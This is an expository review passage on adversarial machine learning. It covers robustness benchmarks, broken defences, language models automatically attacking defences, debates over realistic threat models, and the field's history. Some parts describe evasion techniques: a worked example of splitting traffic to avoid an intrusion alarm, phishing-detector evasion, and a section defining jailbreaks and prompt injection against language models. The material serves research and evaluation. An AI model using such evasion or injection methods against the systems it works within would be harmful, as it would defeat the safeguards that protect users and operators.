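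In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks with no settings for the user to choose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of almost every defence in a large study. The paper also presents a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with more than 120 models. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel.

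A standard attack is a fixed test, so designers can end up building defences that withstand only AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks by outsiders. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool can be enough. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images.

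Poor tests still get published. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, from about 2024, Carlini showed how to break a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. The defended classifier got 92 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. The designers' attack, which was supposed to cause mistakes, raised this to nearly 100 percent. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved the image in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

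### Has progress levelled off?

In the same talk, Carlini claimed that the scores of even the best defences had "plateaued". The results available in 2020 had suggested that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise steadily to about 90 percent by the time he spoke.

Published scores support a weaker version of this claim. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces part of the RobustBench table, which includes a 2019 model with 89.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 59.5 percent under AutoAttack. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, included three later models. The best was from 2023 and scored 71.1 percent.

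| Year of model | Robust accuracy | Average gain per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47% | |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2021 | 66.1% | 3.3 points |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 2.5 points |

The 2017 figure is Athalye and colleagues' result for adversarial training, and AutoAttack might have produced a lower one. If robust accuracy had kept rising at the pace of the first two years, it would have reached about 91 percent in 2024, close to Carlini's projection. Gains slowed to less than half that pace but had not stopped by 2023. CodeSOTA's list is too short to rule out better models since then.

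Some of the gains come from more training data rather than new ideas about defence. The 2019 model learned from extra unlabelled images, and one 2021 entry used 100 million synthetic ones. The scores were also measured on very small photographs. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that adversarial training had proved difficult at ImageNet scale.

### Automating the attacker

If testing a defence properly takes an expert, one remedy is to automate the expert's work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language models can break published defences unaided. Carlini and colleagues began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. A naive Bayes classifier, the same type of program as the early spam filters, reduced these to about 10,000, and the language model GPT-4o reduced them to 1,652. The researchers then chose 211 papers by hand that had public code and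 differed enough from each other. They got the code to run for only 46, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from an online course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

The language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the permitted limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. Carlini and colleagues had the models work in four stages: run the defence, make it possible to compute gradients, try a one-step attack, and extend the attack to many steps.

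Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences, breaking 11 of the 51. It got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, but its one-step attack worked on only 13. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 or 9 of the real defences (the paper gives both figures). Old software caused much of the difficulty, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. When an attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the cause.

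These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Carlini and colleagues expected rapid change, because scores on a well-known programming benchmark had risen from 4 to 55 percent in under a year. Even a perfect attacker would probably not score 51 out of 51, because the set includes several forms of adversarial training, some of which keep more than half of their accuracy against every attack tried so far.

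### Why defences keep failing

Carlini suggests that the problem may be too hard, because the attacker has full access to the network and can change every pixel. This could explain why robust accuracy is nearer 70 percent than 95, but not why designers reported 50 percent for defences whose true figure was zero, since a defence can be measured accurately even when the problem is hard.

A better explanation for the false claims is that designers test their own work. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender must show that there isn't one. When a designer's own attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the designer has an incentive to believe the defence is strong. But some mistakes were subtle enough that careful people missed them. Tramèr and colleagues also blame their own field, research on breaking defences,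 for usually publishing only the final attack and not the failed attempts that led to it. Designers then copied the finished attacks without learning how to devise their own.

The way conferences choose papers probably makes this worse. All thirteen defences had passed review at major conferences, but Carlini and colleagues write that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many defences at once. Someone who checks only one new defence may therefore get no paper out of it. Nobody has measured how much this matters, but it would help to explain why a few people did so much of the checking. Carlini, for example, was an author of all three re-examinations.

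Testing against adaptive attackers has still become more common, and some researchers regard the episode as progress. Tramèr and colleagues found the improvement in testing encouraging and did not claim that the ideas behind the broken defences were worthless. For example, training on images with deleted and reconstructed pixels made a network slightly robust by itself, since they could not get its accuracy below 10 percent. The failures also taught researchers, for example, that adversarial examples need not register as statistically unusual on a detector.

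Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small changes as largely unsolved, but they value it as a research problem because it is precise enough for people to compare methods and build on earlier results. Researchers could measure the rise from 47 to 71 percent only because they agreed on the data, the limit on changes and, eventually, the attack.

An attacker who has to disguise one particular photograph will fail more often than not against a network with 71 percent accuracy under attack. But if any photograph will do, he can try several until he finds one of the 29 percent that the network gets wrong.

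## Whether the research describes real attackers

The attacker in these tests receives a photograph and may change each pixel by a few grey levels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for real attackers who have to work within such limits and found none. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to make small pixel changes the standard problem with his 2014 paper.

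### An attacker nobody could find

Their argument has four steps:

1. If researchers present a defence as a security measure, it should address an attacker who could plausibly exist and who has a reason to attack some real system.
2. Well over fifty recent papers on defences assumed the same attacker. He gets a random example and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm such as L-infinity.
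3. Real attackers rarely need a change to be invisible, and they can often choose what to start from.
4. Most of these defences therefore do not address a security problem, although they may be useful for other reasons.

Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier research on spam, malware and intrusion detection, as well as papers that study small changes for reasons other than security.

To support the third step, they sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

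| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody could tell (*indistinguishable perturbation*) | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content (*content-preserving perturbation*) | A pirate crops the video of a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Anything that a person would take for a normal input (*non-suspicious input*) | A banned visitor disguises his face to fool a camera while guards watch for odd behaviour |
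| Anything that carries a required message or function (*content-constrained input*) | A spammer designs an image from scratch to deliver an advertisement |
| Anything at all (*unconstrained input*) | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's viewers know he has altered the video and do not mind, as long as they can watch the match. The spammer's image has no original to compare it with. In several of these cases a subtler change would help the attacker, for example by delaying detection, but he does not need one to attack.

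Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that defence papers used as motivation. In the most common, an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which would fool every car and require no knowledge of machine learning. In another, the attacker alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A bank employee who looked at the cheque would reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery seems more attractive.

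Even if an attacker did have to avoid notice, a norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible. But if the image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible.

To show how much the choice of limit matters, the group attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its intended limit of 0.3 per pixel. Their attack could change the background freely, but not the strokes of the digit or any pixel within two pixels of them. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A much cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network.

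An attacker can submit unaltered images and hope that the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, so an attacker would need to submit about 8 photographs on average before one is misclassified, down from about 21. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it increases ordinary errors. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision systems in actual use.

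### What small changes might still be good for

The paper includes Goodfellow's dissent from part of this argument. He wrote that the number of errors a network makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other networks. The one-step gradient attack finds an error for most images at the first attempt.

He proposed choosing between networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose that a share p of the images come from an attacker, and that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets all of those wrong. The adversarially trained network got 45.8 percent right under the strongest white-box attack in the earlier table. The two networks are then equally accurate if

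95.2(1 − p) = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

which gives p ≈ 0.15. Adversarial training is worth its cost if more than about 15 percent of images come from an attacker. For a different defence, a comparison reproduced in the paper puts this point at 7.1 percent. But these calculations assume that attackers make small pixel changes, which is the assumption in dispute.

In a footnote, Goodfellow also defends research on small changes as basic research that may later help with realistic kinds of security. His co-authors do not really object, since they recommend presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended norm-bounded robustness as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions mostly involved training networks directly on the toy problem,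 and did not seem to carry over.

Another possible defence of the research, even without an attacker, is that a network that withstands every change of up to 8 grey levels per pixel also withstands any accidental change of that size, such as camera noise. Kearns and Li used a malicious adversary in 1988 for a similar reason. The logic is sound, but it covers few of the accidents that matter. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise of this size rarely fools even an undefended network, and a stop sign that has blown over differs from an upright one by far more than 8 grey levels.

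Rando and colleagues offer a better justification. They argue that norm-bounded robustness is necessary but not sufficient for real security. An attacker who can redraw the background of an image can also change each pixel slightly. If small changes fool a network, he can fool it too, provided he knows as much about it as the attacker in the test. A test within the standard limits is therefore informative about real attackers mainly when the attack succeeds.

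### Programs that still have to run

An attacker who has computed the best pixel values for an image can use them as they are. A malware detector, however, first converts a program into a list of features. A **feature-space attack** changes this list directly. In a **problem-space attack**, the attacker changes the program itself, which must still run and do its harm.

Intrusion detection has the same problem, and a small example shows how far apart the two kinds of attack can be. Suppose a detector gives each network connection the score

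0.02 × (number of packets) + 0.01 × (average bytes per packet)

and raises an alarm if the score is above 6.2. An intruder wants to send 50,000 bytes of stolen data. If he uses 100 packets of 500 bytes, the score is 2 + 5 = 7, which triggers the alarm. In feature space, he only has to reduce the average size to 400 bytes, and the score drops to 6. But 100 packets of 400 bytes hold only 40,000 bytes. He needs 125 of them to send everything, and the score is then 6.5. No other number of packets works either, because the lowest possible score for 50,000 bytes in one connection is about 6.3.

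The feature-space attack therefore works in theory but not on the network. It also does not include the intruder's easiest option, which is to split the data between two connections. Each connection then has 50 packets of 500 bytes and scores 6, so neither raises an alarm.

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors partly accounted for this problem by letting the attacker add keywords but not remove them. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two later papers that defended malware detectors against an attacker they consider implausible, one who takes a random malicious program and changes a few of its features. A malware author can choose any program that delivers the payload, and sophisticated authors already routinely encrypt the payload and randomise the code that decrypts it, which can change a large share of the features. A limit on the number of changed features can therefore allow changes that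 no working program could have, while ruling out changes that are easy to make.

Gilmer and colleagues add that companies often expect a determined attacker to get past a learned malware detector. The detector can still help catch known types of malware from unsophisticated attackers, or help decide which expert should examine a suspicious file.

Two papers on intrusion detection reach similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier study of practicality for considering only feature-space attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers cannot see a detector's gradients and that operators do not design detectors for outsiders to query. On this view, the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge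 of the model.

Gradient attacks might still show what a patient attacker could achieve. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This would be much like a gradient attack, but less efficient at choosing which changes to try. The attacker would also need a way to tell which change was best and, if unable to query the detector, would have to rely on a substitute for it.

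### Evidence from practice

Several groups have asked people who build or protect learning systems what they worry about. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.) None chose physical adversarial examples, such as altered road signs, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones.

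Only six organisations were prepared to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware as the main threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". But only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, so these answers are weak evidence about actual risk. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many respondents chose poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abusive messages within a day.

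For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Some reported that attackers had evaded or poisoned their systems, but respondents worried more about ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system. Those who dismissed an attack often said the way they used their model made it infeasible. People who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated the attacks as more concerning, but only 28.7 percent claimed such knowledge. In a later paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI. They noted that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a larger system.

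Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Concern about attacks was associated with an education in security but not with one in machine learning. With so few participants, the association could easily be due to chance, though it fits Grosse and colleagues' finding about knowledge. Some participants came from a 2023 conference, so their answers may be older than the publication date suggests. The academic half of the study tested two teaching exercises on 15 students and did not address whether real attacks resemble published ones.

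Unlike these surveys, which record opinions and memories, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks directly. Apruzzese and colleagues had the idea after the Dagstuhl seminar of July 2022, where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". In a talk on the paper, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

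They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined closely, the phishers had used tricks that security experts had known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 100 such pages, with tricks such as blurred logos and added background patterns. For their own later study, Yuan, Hao and colleagues used the 28 pages that imitated brands they had chosen to test.

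A contest in 2021 also favoured expertise over computation. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should count an attacker's working time as well as his queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning they reviewed from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

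Real systems can also make it hard for attackers to learn from queries. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine learned and hand-written rules. The first layers block attacks that need large numbers of attempts, and the final decision is delayed, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change affected it. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments, who sent tens of thousands of test messages, would probably have little success against this system.

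This evidence makes it likely that most attackers use simple methods, but it cannot rule out gradient attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues say themselves that they "cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported. The phishing data have a more specific gap, because they consist of pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attack that makes a classifier as wrong as possible leaves it confident, so pages from a successful gradient attack might never have been in the sample. (Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, which would make them better evidence of successful evasion but leave the same gap.)

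A phishing page that gets past a detector must still deceive people. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to identify phishing pages from screenshots of websites. Half of the participants saw unaltered phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had got past a detector. Some of these evasive pages came from real phishers, and the researchers made the others in four ways. Three of the four worked about as well on people as unaltered phishing pages. Participants tended to overlook a new background, which changes much of the image, but noticed added typing errors, which change very little of it. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' objection to using norms to measure what people notice. The real phishers' evasive pages were easier to recognise than unaltered ones, so these attackers may have lost some victims by evading the detector.

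### Language models

Real attackers are easier to find now that much of the field studies large language models. In a **jailbreak**, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In a **prompt injection**, someone puts instructions into material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Rando and colleagues report that handwritten instructions often work. These attackers do not need gradients or invisible changes, and most would fit in the last two rows of Gilmer and colleagues' table.

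Rando and colleagues nevertheless argue that the problems the research addresses have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their paper first appeared in 2025 and was published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which develops language models.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within a set limit and the classifier gives the wrong label. Success is harder to define for a jailbreak, because it depends on whether the output is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harmful output. A limit on the prompt is also hard to justify. Image attacks need a limit because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog doesn't count as an attack, so the cat has to stay recognisable. Developers want a language model to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt is, so the attacker can write anything.

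Some researchers also try to protect models against attackers who can retrain them, which anyone can do when a model's weights are public. Earlier work excluded such attackers because they could easily destroy an image classifier's accuracy.

Problems with training data have also become vaguer. "Unlearning" originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and exact methods exist for this. Developers now want to remove a whole topic from a model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the model good at biology, but no list of examples corresponds to that topic. It is also hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular book, because it may have learned the plot from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

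Gradients are less useful against language models because text consists of separate tokens, which an attacker cannot change by small amounts. There is also no formula for harmfulness to maximise, so researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and people still find stronger attacks than programs do. This weakens two of the field's main tools, adversarial training and the testing of defences, because both depend on a supply of strong attacks.

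Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can produce misleading results. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them. A defence that filters answers in the same way as the judge will block those 80. The judge classifies the other 20 as harmless, so the measured success rate of the attacks is zero although the true rate is 20 percent. A defence can also get a perfect score by refusing every request, so researchers have to measure how useful the model still is, and no single test covers everything people use it for. Companies update many of the leading models without announcing it, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

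These difficulties are less serious for prompt injection, where the attacker often has a definite aim, such as getting the model to send an email, and researchers can check whether it did. But they still need a realistic test environment, and the attacker's options are still unlimited.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including the view that the problems look harder because researchers have finally started to work on real ones. Gilmer and colleagues had called for a similar change in 2018. Researchers could also set artificial limits on attacks against language models, for example by allowing an attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length, but most have chosen to study attackers without such limits.

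Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model can refuse to give certain information in any context, whereas an image classifier that must never call a cat guacamole must still recognise guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, including the answers to several questions that each look harmless. Some researchers hope to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, but detectors for adversarial images also seemed promising at first and later proved unreliable.

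A third view is that combining imperfect safeguards may be enough, as it may be in Facebook's spam detection. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but are concerned that companies keep parts of them secret, which prevents outsiders from testing them properly.

The remaining view is that newer models are already harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may generally be true, but say that most models still produce harmful output under attack, so the worst case has barely improved. The paper's full title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, therefore claims more than its text does. How much the worst case matters depends on the possible harm. If spammers choose the cheapest method that works, a filter succeeds when it makes spam unprofitable, even if some messages get through. But a single successful attack may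 be unacceptable if it produces instructions that could help someone kill many people.

Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. Gilmer and colleagues had given similar advice. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues prefer small, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. But solutions to the earlier toy problem did not seem to work against other attacks, and solutions to a toy problem for language models could fail in the same way.

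## How the history of two strands is used to organise the field

Biggio and Roli argue that after 2014, deep-learning researchers largely failed to read what others had learned from older kinds of model, and that newcomers wrongly thought the field began that year. Later authors have used the history to decide which results were new and which kinds of research belong together.

### When the field began

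The field existed before anyone attacked a deep network. Biggio and Roli count Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 paper on spam as its first, followed by Lowd and Meek's in 2005. By 2014, researchers had also held workshops, published a taxonomy and named the field.

The choice of 2004 is harder to defend. Biggio and Roli themselves mention the gelatin fingers of 2002 as earlier work. Researchers also evaded intrusion detectors that year, and Kearns and Li published their theorem on malicious training data in 1988. The best argument for 2004 is probably that Dalvi and colleagues modelled both a learned classifier and an opponent who responds to it that year.

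Later surveys repeat the 2004 date without adding much evidence. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, also call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, and they cite mostly the same early papers and workshops. They mistakenly list Biggio and Roli's survey among those that accept the 2014 date.

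In his 2025 lecture, Biggio still insists that the field did not start in 2014, but he divides its history into the decades before and after adversarial examples, with 2014 as the boundary. He also describes Szegedy and colleagues' work as an "independent discovery" on one slide and as "independently re-discovered" on another. The first description fits the dates better, since Biggio's group presented its attack in September 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper that December. The timeline in Biggio and Roli's survey puts the two papers a year apart because it uses the dates of peer-reviewed publication.

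### How close the rediscoveries are

Biggio and Roli name several results that they think deep-learning researchers found again. Some match the earlier work much better than others.

The two strands used substitute models in closely similar ways. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. This flattens the second network's output, leaving little gradient for an attack to use. In 2017, Papernot and others got around the defence by attacking a smoother substitute and using the resulting inputs against the original. Biggio and colleagues had used much the same method in 2013, when their attacker with limited knowledge queried a PDF detector for labels and trained a copy of it.

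The 2013 experiment was narrower, though. Biggio and Roli write in one place that it was the first to show transfer between learning algorithms, but elsewhere they correctly say that the substitute was trained with the same algorithm on different data. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between networks with different layer sizes, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested it between a deep network and a linear classifier.

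Both strands used projected gradient descent in nearly the same form. Biggio's group used it in 2013, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues used it on deep networks in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point. But projected gradient methods had been standard in optimisation since the 1960s. Anyone who writes an attack as a constrained optimisation problem is likely to try one, so two groups could easily have arrived at it separately.

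Biggio and Roli also see their own approach, making the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, in the attack with which Carlini and Wagner broke distillation again in 2017. This match is only partial. In the notation used earlier, where s_k is the score of the correct class and s_l the highest score of any other, Carlini and Wagner's attack (for any wrong label) is roughly

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(s_k − s_l, −κ)

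The second term stops falling once the wrong class leads by κ, so the attack searches for a small change that achieves this lead. The 2013 attack fixes the size of the change and searches for the largest lead. Suppose the wrong class ties with the correct class at a change of size 3 and gains 2 points for each further unit. Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 4 stops at size 5, while the 2013 attack with the size fixed at 8 reaches a lead of 10. Setting κ to 10 would give the same result, so in this simple case the attacks differ only in which quantity the attacker chooses in advance. Carlini and Wagner knew the earlier work by the time they tested the ten detectors later in 2017, since they borrowed its levels of attacker knowledge.

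Adversarial training only loosely resembles the retraining that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004. They retrained their filter between rounds of a game, using a model of the spammer's costs and profits. Adversarial training has no such model, and it generates new attacks throughout training.

A closer precursor comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that have to work for every value an uncertain quantity might take. In 2009, Huan Xu and colleagues showed that training a linear support vector machine against worst-case changes of limited size is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can lower the score of the correct class by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. The designer can therefore add this amount to the training penalty without generating an attack.

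Changing the limit on the attacker changes the penalty. The table shows how much the score can change per unit of ε under three such limits. It uses the weights of "free" and "pills" in the two earlier spam filters and treats the features as continuous.

| The attacker's limit applies to | The score can change by | Weights 2.6 and 1.0 | Weights 1.8 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest change in any feature | The sum of the weights | 3.6 | 3.6 |
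| The L2 size of the change | The L2 size of the weights | 2.79 | 2.55 |
| The total change over all features | The largest weight | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The last row shows why spreading weight evenly across features helps against a spammer who changes only a few words. Biggio and Roli say that earlier work had justified this idea only by intuition. Biggio's group later used the same reasoning to protect an Android malware detector by penalising its largest weight. Mądry and colleagues' training problem has the same structure as Xu's, but a deep network has no such formula, so they had to search for the worst case. Adversarial training therefore has some of its origins outside both strands.

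Biggio and Roli's strongest complaint is that adversarial examples still seemed to be treated as a new threat to malware detectors after 2014, although researchers had been using the same method to evade such detectors for years.

### What was new in 2014

In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) agree that papers on deep networks seem to have been written without knowledge of the earlier research. As a result, they think, the newer work lacks some perspective, especially on the importance of threat models. But they also identify several changes in 2014.

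One of these is the search for the smallest change that causes a mistake, which they say researchers had not yet adopted. This is not quite right, because Dalvi and colleagues had looked for the successful change to a message that took the least effort, as had Lowd and Meek. The surprise in 2014 was how small the change could be. The changes to spam messages and to the digits in the 2013 paper were easy to see, but those that fooled AlexNet were nearly invisible, and no result from the security strand had predicted this.

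Transfer also had implications for learning theory. Serban and colleagues note that if an input designed for one type of model fools another, the two probably draw similar boundaries between classes despite being built differently. The PDF experiment couldn't show this because its attacker trained a copy with the same algorithm.

They also distinguish "security functionality" from "secure functionality". Earlier research mostly concerned systems that provide security, such as spam filters and virus detectors. Later research examines the security of any kind of machine learning application. This gave researchers far more systems to study, but many of the new ones had no obvious opponent.

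Biggio and Roli are mostly right about methods of attack and evaluation, but "rediscovery" is a poor description of what Szegedy and colleagues found about deep networks.

### Are they two traditions?

Biggio's timeline of research on evasion, which names a venue for 18 papers, shows nearly the opposite of the publishing pattern one would expect if the strands were separate traditions. In separate traditions, security researchers would be expected to publish at security conferences and deep-learning researchers at machine learning conferences.

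| Papers about | Machine learning or data-mining venue | Security or anti-spam venue |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 3 | 5 |
| Other classifiers | 6 | 4 |

One researcher picked these papers to illustrate a talk, so the exact numbers mean little. But some of the best-known cases fit the same pattern. Dalvi and colleagues presented their paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, and Lowd and Meek presented theirs there a year later. Distillation and the attacks that broke it all appeared at security conferences. Biggio and Roli cite eight recent papers from computer security and three from computer vision that implicitly accept the 2014 date, so security researchers overlooked the older work too.

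The researchers are also hard to sort into two strands. The Cagliari group came from pattern recognition, an engineering field concerned with recognising things like fingerprints and handwriting, and Biggio and Roli published their survey in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. In 2002, David Wagner studied how to disguise attacks from intrusion detectors, long before he and Carlini attacked defences for deep networks. Dawn Song co-wrote the 2006 paper on misleading worm detectors and has since worked on attacks against deep networks and language models.

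Attacks on privacy are difficult to place in either strand. In **membership inference**, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In **model inversion**, the attacker tries to reconstruct training inputs, such as someone's face. Neither attack has to make the model err. Membership inference has a precursor in genetics, where Nils Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that one could tell from summary statistics whether a person's DNA was part of a mixed sample. Privacy research also had its own theory before 2014, about how to limit the effect of any one person's data on a published result.

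The strands seem to differ most in the problems they started with, but even this difference faded quickly, because many researchers later presented their work on deep networks as security research. The study of poisoning spread the other way, from security to deep learning. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that most of the literature on poisoning now concerns image classifiers, although cybersecurity researchers studied it first.

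Citations could provide a better test. If the strands were separate, papers on deep networks would mostly cite each other and seldom cite the early work on spam and intrusion detection. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, come closest to such a study. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they worked, groups scientific papers into clusters by who cites whom. They found three clusters with a lot of research on robustness.

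| Main subject of the cluster | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 |
| Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, with some use of AI for cybersecurity | 967 |
| Testing and verifying learning systems, with some work on adversarial examples | 781 |

The clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, and the two most cited papers are by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues. This could mean that the two strands are separate literatures, or only that there were few early papers. A hundred early papers would be less than 2 percent of the 6,154 papers and would barely show on a chart of publications by year.

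The method also made early papers less likely to appear. Toner and Acharya kept only clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI, and judged each cluster by titles from the previous five years. A 2005 paper on spam filters might well belong to a cluster about email or network security, which they would have discarded. They were mapping research on AI safety, not comparing the strands. A comparison would require choosing the early papers in advance, then counting how often later papers cite them and how often the later papers cite each other.

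### Signs of a merger

By 2016, some researchers were trying to bring the work together. Papernot and colleagues described it as "fragmented across several research communities", including machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation. They proposed one threat model for the whole process, from collecting data to acting on a prediction. In a self-driving car, that process includes the camera, the software that prepares the image, the network that recognises a stop sign and the command to brake. Their survey covers evasion, poisoning, privacy and model stealing, so it does not depend on dividing the field into two strands.

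The organisers of the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar came from both strands. Carlini had worked on deep networks, while Biggio, Laskov and Konrad Rieck had worked on learning for computer security. In their report, *Security of Machine Learning*, they say they wanted to bring together researchers from machine learning and information security. Laskov and Carlini joined the same working group, "Letting attackers pay for the beer". The report dates powerful attacks on mainstream learning algorithms to "the early 2010s", which is neither of the disputed starting dates.

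The field has also had a dedicated conference since 2023, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* appeared at its first meeting.

Recognition for early work is weaker evidence of a merger. In 2022, the machine learning conference ICML gave its Test of Time Award to the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines. The committee called it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on a now widely studied subject, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) lists a well-known paper on large neural networks by Quoc Le and colleagues as an honourable mention. But ICML had itself published the poisoning paper, so the award does not show that machine learning researchers had come to accept work from outside their field.

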